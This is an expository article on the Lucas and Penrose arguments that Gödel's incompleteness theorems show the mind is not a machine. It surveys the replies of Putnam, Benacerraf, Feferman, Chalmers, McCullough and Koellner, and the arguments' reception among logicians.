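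Lucas's argument needs a mind that can recognise every consistent system, and the halting problem shows how strong that assumption is. For any program and input, we can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that the program never halts on that input. If the program does halt, Peano arithmetic can prove this by tracing each step of the computation, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the program never halts, the new axiom is true and the enlarged system is consistent. A mind that could recognise every consistent system could therefore recognise every program that runs forever. By running a program long enough, anybody can recognise one that halts, so this mind could determine whether any given program halts. No machine can do this, so crediting the mind with this ability assumes from the start that it surpasses every machine.

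Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Peano arithmetic with the hypothesis added as an axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When he wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether this system was consistent. Even a proof of the hypothesis would not be enough for Lucas, because his argument requires the mind to be able to settle every question of this type.

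### Taking the mechanist's word for it

In 1968 Lucas gave a different answer in *Satan stultified* (Lucas, reprinted 2003), saying that he could get the premise that the machine T is consistent "from the mechanist himself." A mechanist who claims that T is equivalent to Lucas must hold that T is consistent, since an inconsistent machine would assert anything. Once the mechanist grants this, Lucas can assert T's Gödel sentence, which T cannot prove.

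Lucas later described this as an examination in two stages. He asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence, and holds that a mechanist who does not know has not prepared his case properly. If the machine can prove the sentence, it is inconsistent and fails the first stage. If it cannot, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. The Gödel sentence is then true, and the machine fails the second stage because Lucas can say that the sentence is true while the machine cannot prove it.

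Putnam had anticipated part of this at a discussion at MIT in October 1967, when he set out Lucas's argument in five lines and rejected one of the inferences. Lucas can see that if T is consistent, then U is true, but it does not follow that if T is consistent, then Lucas can see that U is true. Similarly, someone who has bet on heads can see that if a coin hidden under a cup landed heads, she has won. But even if it did land heads, she can't see that she has won until someone lifts the cup.

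Lucas replied that Putnam's objection works only when one person is talking about another. In the first person, he said, "while I am making an assumption, I am entitled to assume it". If he supposes that he is T and that T is consistent, he may conclude within that supposition that U is true. This is correct, and the gambler may likewise suppose that the coin landed heads and conclude that she has won. But when she drops the supposition, she knows only that she has won if the coin landed heads. Similarly, Lucas is left with only the statement that U is true if T is consistent, which T can also prove.

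The examination does work against a mechanist who knows for certain that T is consistent. Even then, the comparison is unfair, because the mechanist has given Lucas a premise that T lacks. If a programmer added that premise to T, it could derive U as well. Lucas would object that this makes T a different machine, but by that standard he should compare what the original T can prove with what he could prove before he spoke to the mechanist.

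### Inconsistent minds and machines that correct themselves

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and Gödel's theorem does not limit it. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies. When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they withdraw one of the statements, and they are not willing to assert just anything.

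Lucas considered a machine with a rule for hiding its contradictions, such as rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He thought this too arbitrary to model reasoning, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another. He admitted that a contradiction might also lie so deep that nobody ever meets it, and gave the example of naive set theory, which had seemed to be common sense until logicians derived contradictions from it. In his 1990 retrospect he conceded that against this position "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He argued instead that it leads to nihilism, because nobody can make a rational case for mechanism if reason itself is inconsistent. But when naive set theory failed, mathematicians went on reasoning, replacing the faulty axioms and keeping most of the mathematics.

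Lucas also claimed that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results". This is not true in general. A program could take descriptions of formal systems, assert each system's Gödel sentence straight away, and then search that system for a contradiction, withdrawing the assertion if it finds one. It would never withdraw the Gödel sentence of a consistent system, and it would eventually correct itself about every inconsistent one.

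The assertions that this program never withdraws are therefore all true, and they include the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. No consistent formal system can prove all of these Gödel sentences, because it cannot prove its own. Gödel's theorem concerns what a machine proves once and for all, so it does not rule out this program, which sometimes changes its answer. The program cannot certify that any particular assertion is final. But people who trust set theory because nobody has found a contradiction in it are in much the same position, and Lucas described human reasoners as fallible and self-correcting.

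### Benacerraf's unknown machine

Paul Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003) was the most influential early criticism of Lucas. Benacerraf first objected that Lucas used "prove" in two senses. A machine cannot derive its Gödel sentence from its axioms, but neither can Lucas. Lucas has an informal argument for the sentence, and Gödel's theorem does not show that the machine could not produce informal arguments too. Lucas replied that anything a machine produces as true, formally or informally, comes from its program and so belongs to some formal system.

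Benacerraf then tried to build the best version of the argument he could. He assumed that everything he can prove is true, and he derived a contradiction from three further assumptions about some machine:

- He can prove that the machine is adequate for arithmetic.
- He can prove that everything the machine proves is something he can prove.
- The machine can prove everything that follows from what he can prove.

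A contradiction shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Lucas rejects the last and concludes that the mind surpasses the machine. Benacerraf pointed out that one could just as well reject one of the first two, which concern Lucas's knowledge of the machine. Lucas might be a machine with a program so complicated that he cannot find out what it is. Benacerraf wrote that the nature of such a machine would prevent it from obeying Socrates's instruction to know itself.

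This is essentially the possibility that Gödel left open in 1951. It also undermines Lucas's contest, in which the mechanist has to specify a machine. Benacerraf observed that the mechanist is only human, so his failure to specify a machine that defeats Lucas proves nothing about machines too complicated for him to describe.

Lucas responded that even Satan could not win, and that mechanism has no content if its defenders never specify which machine the mind is. He asked why anyone should suppose that a black box nobody may look inside contains a machine rather than a little man. But people can have good evidence that a sealed device runs on a program without knowing what the program is. Similarly, mechanists can cite what scientists learn about neurons without being able to write out the brain's program.

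Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a subtler kind of inconsistency. Benacerraf's mechanist says that Lucas is some machine, although for each particular machine there is an argument that Lucas is not that one. The charge would be serious if Lucas had an argument for every machine, but he has one only for machines that he can recognise as consistent. If he is a machine, he may be one whose consistency he cannot recognise.

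### Lewis's objection and the Whiteley sentence

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis raised a related objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises. Lewis granted that no machine can produce all of the true statements that make up what he called Lucas arithmetic, which is roughly Peano arithmetic extended with the Gödel sentences that Lucas relies on. Anybody who could produce all of them would therefore not be a machine. But Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas can tell, in general, whether a given statement belongs to Lucas arithmetic.

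Lucas answered in 1970 that he needs only a small part of Lucas arithmetic, namely the one statement that the given machine cannot produce. This is enough for a single round of the contest. But to show that he is not a machine, he has to be able to find and verify the right statement for any machine the mechanist names. If he is a machine and the mechanist names that machine, he cannot verify the statement he needs.

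C. Whiteley, who was not defending mechanism, called Lucas's whole argument a kind of "logical conjuring-trick" in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the journal that had published it. His best-known point is that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" poses much the same problem for Lucas as a Gödel sentence does for a machine. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see this, and so can see that the sentence is true.

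Lucas's retrospect suggests an answer, although he was writing about the liar paradox. He thought one can dismiss "this statement is untrue" because it is unclear what the statement is until somebody has made it. Gödel avoided this difficulty by constructing an ordinary statement of arithmetic that refers to itself only through a code. Whiteley's sentence is in English and depends on the vague idea of consistent assertion, so it does not establish an arithmetical truth that Lucas cannot know. But it shows that a speaker can be unable to assert a sentence that others can see to be true, and that this inability alone does not make the speaker a machine.

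### Koellner's framework

Much of the dispute is hard to settle because Lucas and his critics rarely stated their assumptions about what a mind can prove. Koellner, building on work by the logician William Reinhardt, made the assumptions explicit and then asked what follows from them. He uses three notions:

- F is the set of statements that a given formal system proves. Turing's analysis of computation makes this notion fully precise.
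- T is the set of true statements. Koellner does not define truth in simpler terms but gives rules for it, such as that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true. To avoid paradoxes, the rules apply only to statements that do not themselves mention truth.
- K is the set of statements that an idealised human mind can prove by any means. This notion is also governed by rules.

Four rules govern K, which stands for what the ideal mind can prove. The ideal mind can prove every truth of elementary logic. If it can prove A and "if A, then B", it can prove B. Whatever it can prove is true. If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A. These rules, together with Peano arithmetic and the rules for truth, form a system called EAT. The ideal mind can also prove all the axioms of EAT.

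No actual person satisfies these rules, because most truths of elementary logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner deliberately grants the mind this much power, since a stronger mind should make it easier for Lucas to show that the mind surpasses every machine.

Gödel's disjunction then has a short proof. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly what the ideal mind can prove, so F = K. Everything in K is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent. Its Gödel sentence G is then true but not provable in F, and F does not prove the negation of G either, because the negation is false. Since F = K, the ideal mind can prove neither G nor its negation. So either no formal system matches the mind, or there is a truth that the mind can neither prove nor refute. Reinhardt showed that this proof can be carried out within EAT, which supports Gödel's description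 of the disjunction as mathematically established.

To find out whether EAT also implies that no machine matches the mind, Koellner distinguishes three versions of mechanism.

| Version of mechanism | What it asserts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some machine produces exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Compatible with EAT (Reinhardt) |
| Strong | The ideal mind can prove that some machine does so | Compatible with EAT (Carlson) |
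| Super strong | There is a particular machine of which the ideal mind can prove this | EAT refutes it (Reinhardt) |

Gödel's reasoning from 1951 refutes the super strong version. If the ideal mind could prove that it matched a particular machine, it could also prove that all the machine's output was true, and hence that the machine was consistent. But the machine cannot prove its own consistency, so it would not match the mind.

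In the strong version, the ideal mind knows that it is a machine, and in the super strong version, it also knows which machine it is. The first could be true without the second, just as a person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had confused these two claims.

Reinhardt's result about the weak version means that no argument using only the principles of EAT can show that the mind surpasses all machines. If such an argument worked, adding the assumption that some machine matches the mind to those principles would produce a contradiction, and Reinhardt proved that it does not. Timothy Carlson proved the harder result about the strong version in 2000.

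EAT does not prove mechanism either. Its rules for K all still hold if "the ideal mind can prove A" means "A is true". On that reading, the ideal mind knows every truth of arithmetic, and no machine can produce all of those truths. EAT is therefore consistent both with the mind being a machine and with its surpassing every machine.

### What remains of the case against mechanism

Gödel's disjunction still holds as a theorem about an idealised mind that proves only truths. It is also still true that nobody can know with mathematical certainty that a fully specified machine is sound and matches everything they can prove. Raatikainen calls this "a rather minute victory for anti-mechanism", because few mechanists claim such certainty. A mechanist may have general scientific reasons to think that some machine matches the mind, or even good but inconclusive evidence that a particular one does.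 Gödel agreed, telling Wang in 1972 that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and "even be empirically discoverable", although nobody could prove that it was equivalent.

Lucas was encouraged that his critics disagreed about where he had gone wrong. Krajewski admits that the disagreement is awkward, since some critics suppose that people are consistent machines who do not know it, and others that people are inconsistent machines. But the two objections together cover both cases, so Lucas needs to answer both.

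He also came to claim less for the mathematics. In 1968 he accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as a theorem. In 1990 he described the general part of the argument as "hand-waving". That part is the confidence that a mind that has understood the method can always apply it again, while the mathematics refutes particular claims about particular machines.

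Gödel's reasons for that confidence included the ability of mathematicians to find ever stronger axioms for set theory. This is some evidence that human mathematics does not stay within any one system that people have written down. It is weak evidence that no machine could do the same, because for any finite record of new axioms, some machine could have produced it. An argument for the stronger conclusion needs a principle about minds, proof or truth that EAT lacks. Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes of truth would supply one, and Penrose's 1994 argument relies on reasoning about truth that EAT cannot express.

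## Penrose's two arguments and the replies to them

Lucas had no general way to tell whether a machine was consistent, and so whether its Gödel sentence was true. Roger Penrose tried to avoid this problem with two arguments. First, he argued that if a formal system captured mathematicians' own reasoning, they could see that it was sound. His second argument did not require anyone to inspect the system.

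Penrose (1996) recalled that he had come close to thinking of the mind as a computer until he sat in on a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953 and learned what Gödel had proved. His book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) used the theorem in much the same way as Lucas had. In 1990 Penrose answered a large set of critical reviews by saying that none of the critics had grasped the argument and that "I should have explained things more clearly" (quoted in Lucas, *The Gödelian Argument*, 2003). *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) explains the argument at much greater length, replies to twenty possible objections and adds the second argument. Nine commentators then discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*.

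### Knowably sound procedures

The first argument starts from a version of Gödel's theorem about computations. Suppose that A is a sound procedure for recognising computations that never halt. Soundness here means that, given two numbers *q* and *n*, A halts only if program *q* runs forever on input *n*. A need not halt for every such computation.

Running A on the pair *n*, *n* is a computation that depends only on *n*, so some program *k* performs it on input *n*. When *n* is *k*, A's run on the pair *k*, *k* is the same computation as program *k*'s run on input *k*. If this computation halted, A would have certified that it never halts. Since A is sound, the computation never halts, so A never certifies this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this reasoning and learn something that A cannot establish.

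Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using "a knowably sound algorithm", meaning one they could know to be sound. This follows validly, and it is essentially what Gödel had concluded in 1951. Penrose pointed out that none of the nine commentators disputed it. He also listed the ways a mechanist can accept it. The algorithm behind human mathematics may be unsound, people may be unable to discover what it is, or they may know the algorithm without being able to know that it is the one they use.

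### Feferman's corrections

The logician Solomon Feferman found a series of mistakes in the book's account of the logic. The most conspicuous, described in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (Feferman, 1995), concerns ω-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. A system is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks that property. Penrose mistook the statement that a system is ω-consistent, which is logically more complex, for a P-sentence, his term for a statement that a particular computation never halts. His argument needs only ordinary consistency, and he corrected the error in later printings.

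Penrose also wrote that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Feferman's counterexample is the system F, which consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. F is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, which implies that Peano arithmetic, a part of F, is consistent. Adding the sentence to F therefore contradicts the false axiom and makes the system inconsistent. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, points out that people who imagine adding consistency statements forever often overlook this, and that the process needs a stronger starting assumption than consistency.

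A third problem was that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. Sometimes he meant that every P-sentence a system proves is true, and sometimes that everything it proves is true. The first sense is equivalent to consistency in any system that contains Peano arithmetic, because such a system can trace any computation that halts. The system in Feferman's example is sound only in the first sense, because one of its axioms is false.

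Feferman thought that so many errors should make readers wary, but that they did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. He was right about the first argument, which uses a single Gödel sentence and needs only the weaker kind of soundness. Feferman himself already found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction. His reason was that mathematicians reach their proofs through insight and rough reasoning, not by searching mechanically through all possible proofs.

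### Whether mathematicians could recognise their own system

To refute mechanism, Penrose had to show that mathematicians could know that any system F that captured their reasoning was sound. He argued that if F captures what mathematicians can prove, they can see that each of its axioms is true. He thought they must also accept each of its rules as valid, because it is hard to believe that mathematics depends on rules that mathematicians find "fundamentally dubious". A system with true axioms and valid rules is sound, so he concluded that mathematicians would know that F is sound.

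The philosopher David Chalmers rejected the picture of F that this depends on. He pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement, computes for a long time and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but one of the rules may be about as complicated as the program itself. Nobody could tell by studying such a rule whether it was valid. People could rely on it without doubting it, because they would never have thought of it as a rule.

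Scientists might instead learn from studying brains that F matches human reasoning. A mathematician who trusted her own reasoning could then infer that F is consistent. But she would be using information from outside F, so Chalmers saw no conflict with Gödel's theorem, which limits only what F can prove.

Penrose replied that he had meant to show only that such an unrecognisable system is far-fetched, not impossible. It would have to settle questions that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle, and our ancestors' survival never depended on such questions. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding. That is plausible, but a general capacity might be computational, so the point about evolution supports neither side.

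Penrose also complained that critics wrote about a mathematician's personal algorithm, when he had meant the methods that all mathematicians share and ought to be able to know. Mathematicians publish proofs that other people can check, but they may not be able to write down whatever in their brains leads them to accept a new axiom.

In his most detailed answer, Penrose supposes that engineers use neural networks, simulated evolution and similar techniques to produce robots that do mathematics. The robots may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but the engineers know the procedure that produced them. In principle, they could use it to define a formal system containing everything that the robots would ever assert as beyond doubt. This makes the system knowable, which answers part of Chalmers's objection. But the engineers could know how they made a robot without knowing whether its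 assertions are true, just as a company can know exactly how it trained a neural network without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Penrose therefore needed another way for the robots to know that they were sound.

(Penrose presented this material partly as a dialogue between a robot and its maker, and remarked that he did not believe a computer could really converse so fluently. Language models now can.)

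### The second argument

In the second argument, the thinker's knowledge of soundness comes from trust in her own reasoning. "I am F" is short for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use." In the version in Penrose's reply, a mathematician who is shown F reasons roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Methods of mathematical proof establish only truths, so F is sound.
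3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an additional axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established beyond doubt that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
6. If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can establish, including the conditional statement in step 5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can prove the Gödel sentence of F′.
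7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considered this a much better argument than the first, and noted that most commentators had missed it. The mathematician doesn't have to study the rules of F. She also avoids the problem Lucas had, who was left with a conditional statement that the machine could prove too. If she is F, then F cannot prove the conditional statement in step 5.

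Chalmers's summary starts from the same supposition, but its second step uses the stronger assumption "I know that I am F". He therefore took the argument to show only that nobody could know that they are F. Even that would be striking, since it would rule out discovering by experiment which system matches human mathematics, which Gödel had thought possible. Penrose replied that supposing "I am F" is enough, and that his conclusion is therefore stronger.

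### The contradiction does not depend on mechanism

Chalmers located the fault in step 2, where the mathematician takes for granted that her own methods are sound. He and Daryl McCullough, another commentator, showed that this kind of certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine.

Let "believes" mean "accepts as beyond doubt". The derivation makes four assumptions about a reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic:

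- **A1.** If she can establish a statement, she can establish that she believes it.
- **A2.** She knows that if she believes both X and "if X, then Y", she believes Y.
- **A3.** She knows that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- **A4.** She can establish that she does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's coding method then gives a sentence G that she can prove equivalent to "I do not believe G". Chalmers's derivation, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

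| Step | What she can establish | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I believe G, I believe that I do not believe G | The meaning of G, with A1 and A2 |
| 2 | If I believe G, I believe that I believe G | A3 |
| 3 | If I believe G, I believe a contradiction | Steps 1 and 2, with A2 |
| 4 | I do not believe G | Step 3 and A4 |
| 5 | G | Step 4 and the meaning of G |
| 6 | I believe G | Step 5 and A1 |

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. No step requires the reasoner's beliefs to be the output of a program, so the same contradiction arises for a mind that surpasses every machine.

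In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, McCullough (1995) describes a theory whose theorems no program can list but that is still subject to Gödel's theorem. Its axioms are those of standard set theory together with every true statement of arithmetic. The theory can define what it means to be one of its own theorems, which is enough for Gödel's reasoning to apply, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

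At least one of the four assumptions must therefore be false. Chalmers blamed A4, because the others require only that the reasoner has some awareness of her own beliefs and can draw simple inferences. Penrose could reject one of the other three instead, but his own argument relies on abilities of the same kind. He cannot remove the contradiction by rejecting mechanism, since mechanism is not one of the assumptions.

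Johannes Stern's *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* makes this objection more precise by reconstructing the second argument line by line. Stern finds that the argument needs two general principles about human proof. One is that whatever people can prove is true, and the other is that any statement that has a proof counts as something people can prove. With both principles, every step is valid. But John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 had shown that these principles are inconsistent with each other if they apply to all sentences. Since anything follows from inconsistent premises, they imply both that the mind is not a machine and that it is one.

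### What it costs to give up certainty

Penrose found it very hard to accept that mathematicians cannot be certain of their own soundness. A proof is meant to produce belief, and anyone who trusts a set of methods seems committed to thinking that they do not lead to falsehoods. He allowed that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but held that people can perceive an ideal standard by which those mistakes can be corrected. He wrote that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse.

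Even if we give up A4, mathematicians can still be sound and have excellent evidence that they are. They lack only a guarantee, itself beyond doubt, that everything they will ever regard as beyond doubt is true, and science has never needed such a guarantee.

McCullough uses a thought experiment to show that the missing certainty is not due to a lack of intelligence. An experimenter asks a person to answer questions by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button, and one of the questions is "Will you press the 'no' button?" Either answer would be false, but the person can press neither button and privately know that the answer is no. The experimenter then replaces the buttons with brain probes that light a "yes" or a "no" lamp according to what the person believes, and asks whether the "no" lamp will light. Private knowledge no longer helps, because the "no" lamp lights if the person believes the answer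 is no. If the person's beliefs are all true, the lamp stays dark, but the person cannot correctly believe this. Someone who reasoned from certainty about her own soundness would wrongly conclude that the lamp will stay dark.

He also describes how a careful mathematician could become inconsistent. She extends Peano arithmetic with one Gödel sentence after another, as in Lucas's contest, then sums up each series in a stronger theory and applies the same method to that theory. Each step looks safe, but if she formalises all of her reasoning, including her habit of trusting each new theory, the resulting theory can prove its own consistency and must therefore be inconsistent.

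### Penrose's restriction to P-sentences

Penrose answered Chalmers and McCullough by limiting what the reasoner may assert. He described an ideal reasoner that gives verdicts only on P-sentences and is always right. It can privately reflect that all its verdicts are true without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence G is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to judge it. He compared this with set theory, where mathematicians can discuss sets and sets of sets but run into paradox if they discuss the set of all sets. He added that in *Shadows of the Mind* he had been careful to apply the second argument only to P-sentences.

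The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust a limited class of its own judgements. This does not save the second argument, which needs judgements outside that class. Stern found that a restriction to statements of arithmetic, which include all P-sentences, makes two of the steps invalid. In step 5, the mathematician counts "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true" among the things people can prove. That statement is partly about people, so it is not a statement of arithmetic.

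The other failure is in step 3, which infers that F′ is sound because it results from adding a true statement to a sound system. This inference is correct if "sound" means that everything the system proves is true, but not if it means only that the P-sentences it proves are true, as Feferman's counterexample shows. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent proves no false P-sentences, and its Gödel sentence is true, yet adding that sentence makes the system inconsistent. Feferman's corrections do not affect the first argument, but one of them counts against Penrose's defence of the second.

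Penrose might reply that the robots in his book assert only P-sentences. But they arrive at some of those sentences by reasoning from their own soundness. If their belief in their soundness is beyond doubt, Chalmers and McCullough's derivation applies to it. If it is open to doubt, so are the P-sentences that depend on it. Penrose suggested that one could repeat the argument for more complicated classes of sentence. Stern thinks the problem would return at each level of such a hierarchy.

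### Koellner's test of the second argument

These replies leave open whether a better treatment of truth could save the argument. The rules for truth in EAT, the system in which Koellner analysed the older arguments, apply only to statements that do not mention truth. The second argument needs rules that also cover statements about truth, because the mathematician reasons about the truth of everything she can prove, including what she has proved about truth and about herself. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), Shapiro suggested that Penrose seemed to rely on completely unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make his premises inconsistent. He found that the usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or add further assumptions.

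Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested the argument in a system called DTK. Its notions of truth and of what the ideal mind can prove are both type-free, meaning that each can apply to statements that mention that same notion. The part about truth comes from a theory that Feferman published in 2008. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that it avoids paradox by separating determinate statements, which can be true or false, from the rest. All statements of arithmetic are determinate, and paradoxical ones like "this sentence is false" are not. DTK allows a step from a statement to the claim that it is true, or from a proof of the statement to the claim that the ideal mind can prove it, only if the statement is determinate.

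Koellner reports five results:

- DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, that either no machine matches the mind or some truths are beyond human proof.
- Penrose's second argument is invalid in DTK.
- DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction.
- This remains so when one strengthens the principles about what the ideal mind can prove.
- There are reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

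The second argument fails in DTK because it twice uses a rule where the rule does not apply. Step 3 treats the supposition "I am F" as a true axiom, and step 5 treats the conditional statement as provable by the mind. Neither statement counts as determinate in DTK.

The first four results are theorems about one system, while the fifth is a judgement about systems that nobody has yet devised. Stern found theories of truth in which a different argument leads to the conclusion that no machine matches the mind, but the argument depends on an oddity in how these theories treat the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true"). Neither the liar sentence nor its negation is true, and an "or" statement is true only if one of its parts is. "The liar sentence holds or it does not" is therefore not true, although classical logic proves it. If the mind proves only truths, it cannot prove this statement,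 whereas any machine that uses classical logic can. The mind then differs from the machine by proving less, whereas Penrose wanted to show that it can prove more. Stern himself does not find the argument convincing.

Corradini and Galvan (2022) partly rescue the argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They interpret "I am F" as a claim about arithmetic alone, which makes the two disputed steps legitimate but weakens the conclusion. It now says that if some formal system matches the mind in arithmetic, the mind knows at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. This would be an interesting difference between minds and formal systems, but it does not refute mechanism, which in this debate is a thesis about mathematics. In a later paper, they add that a difference need not mean that the mind is superior, since DTK also allows for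 a machine that derives arithmetical statements no human can know.

Gödel had hoped that a solution to the paradoxes of truth would yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. DTK contains one well-developed solution, but no such proof follows from it. According to the summary in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, Koellner suspects that the two halves of the disjunction, if they have a definite meaning at all, may be questions that no human proof can settle. Penrose defended his argument again in a 2006 lecture and in a version published in 2011, according to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

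### The proposal of non-computable physics

Penrose believes that the brain obeys physical laws, so if mathematical understanding is not computable, the brain must contain some physical process that no computer could simulate. He looks for this process in a future theory that will unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity.

In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but measuring it gives only one of them. Penrose proposes that superpositions are unstable and, once enough mass is involved, collapse into a single state without an observer. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, and that the outcome can change the strength of connections between neurons. The non-computable element would be the selection of which state remains.

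The idea of spontaneous collapse does not depend on Gödel. Other physicists have proposed similar theories to solve problems within quantum mechanics, and in their theories the choice is random. The claim that the choice is non-computable depends almost entirely on the argument about mathematicians. Penrose also has some reasons from physics, but he calls them "admittedly far from conclusive". As Chalmers notes, a reader who doubts the Gödelian arguments has little reason to accept that physics is non-computable.

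Even if the second argument worked, it might prove too much. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also find out whether any ordinary program halts, which no ordinary program can do. The diagonal argument applies to this machine too, and to a long series of stronger oracles. Penrose accepts that his missing theory must go beyond all of these. McCullough argues that the same reasoning would exclude every mathematical theory of the mind, because any such theory would let us write down a Gödel sentence for human beings. Penrose would then have to give up either our certainty that we are sound, on which his argument depends, or the scientific account of the mind that he wanted physics to provide.

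## What the Gödelian arguments did to belief and research

The Gödelian arguments convinced few logicians but many other people. They seem to have had little effect on AI research, where leading figures dismissed them. They had more influence on other subjects, including logic and quantum theories of consciousness. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results are relevant to what people expected of machines, but not to the claim that Lucas and Penrose based on Gödel's theorem.

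### How opinion among logicians settled

The idea that Gödel's theorem counts against mechanism was respectable before Lucas confidently defended it. In 1950 Paul Rosenbloom ended an exposition of mathematical logic by concluding from the theorem that machines cannot solve some problems and that "brains are indispensable". Krajewski reports that more and more analytic philosophers in the 1950s thought the theorem clearly counted against mechanism, though probably only a few would have sworn that the argument contained no mistakes.

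In Simply Charly's interview *A Strange Piece of Work*, Lucas traced his interest to school, where a classmate read out an essay defending materialism. Lucas objected that if the essay was right, it could never rationally convince him, only manipulate his nervous system. Others had made similar objections, but a determined sceptic could ignore them. Lucas went to Princeton in 1957 to master Gödel's theorem, hoping to build an argument on premises that a sceptic could not deny without self-contradiction.

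This brought the argument to the people best able to check it. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hao Wang joined Putnam and Benacerraf in criticising it, and Krajewski describes rejection as the dominant view among mathematical logicians. Lucas, however, told Simply Charly that AI researchers had "largely conceded" that a Turing machine cannot adequately represent the mind, and were now dreaming up other kinds of artificial intelligence. He did not name anyone who had conceded this. Neural networks run on ordinary computers, so a Turing machine can compute whatever they produce, even though they look very different from a system of axioms.

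### The exchanges of 1990 and 1995

In 1990, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Penrose's summary of *The Emperor's New Mind* with short commentaries from many fields and his reply. One commentator, the logician George Boolos, doubted that mathematicians can simply see that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. Gottlob Frege had trusted his own axioms until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Boolos suggested that, for all anyone knows, mathematicians today are in Frege's position.

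Putnam reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* for the *New York Times* in 1994. He called the book's appearance "a sad episode in our current intellectual life" because such an eminent mathematician was defending an argument that, according to Putnam, all experts in mathematical logic had "long rejected as fallacious". Penrose replied in two letters to the newspaper, and in July 1995 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* reprinted the review with a footnote about the second letter.

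Putnam's main objection was that Penrose had overlooked a case. Penrose considered programs simple enough for people to understand fully and programs so complex that nobody could write them down. Putnam imagined a program that fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. People could write it down and run it without understanding it well enough to judge whether all its output was correct. Penrose's argument did not rule out that such a program might match a human mathematician. Modern neural networks are similar, since engineers can copy and run them without being able to read off what their billions of weights do.

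Putnam also objected that Penrose was describing an ideal mathematician. What an ideal mathematician ought to accept is a question about norms, whereas finding the program that an actual mathematician's brain runs would be a scientific discovery. Putnam did not think it would be a problem for physics if no program captured our norms, which undercuts Penrose's reason for wanting new physics.

Putnam's verdict that Penrose's case was a straightforward fallacy fits only Penrose's first argument. Putnam's review does not discuss the second, which Chalmers thought was much better and which Koellner did not analyse in detail until 2018.

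Chalmers made that assessment in the 1995 *Psyche* symposium, which also published the objections by Feferman and McCullough. John McCarthy, the AI researcher who had named the field, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also contributed. Penrose had concluded that AI researchers had no idea how to make a program aware of anything. In response, McCarthy's *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) outlined a design in which one part of a robot's memory would hold the sentences it was currently reasoning with, including sentences about its surroundings, its goals and how it had arrived at its beliefs.

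Gödel's second theorem causes a small problem for this design. To conclude that it does not know someone's telephone number, the robot has to infer that no number follows from its beliefs. Everything follows from inconsistent beliefs, so this conclusion implies that its beliefs are consistent, which it cannot prove from those beliefs alone. McCarthy proposed that the robot conclude only that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not know the number. He treated the theorem as a technical obstacle that a programmer could work around.

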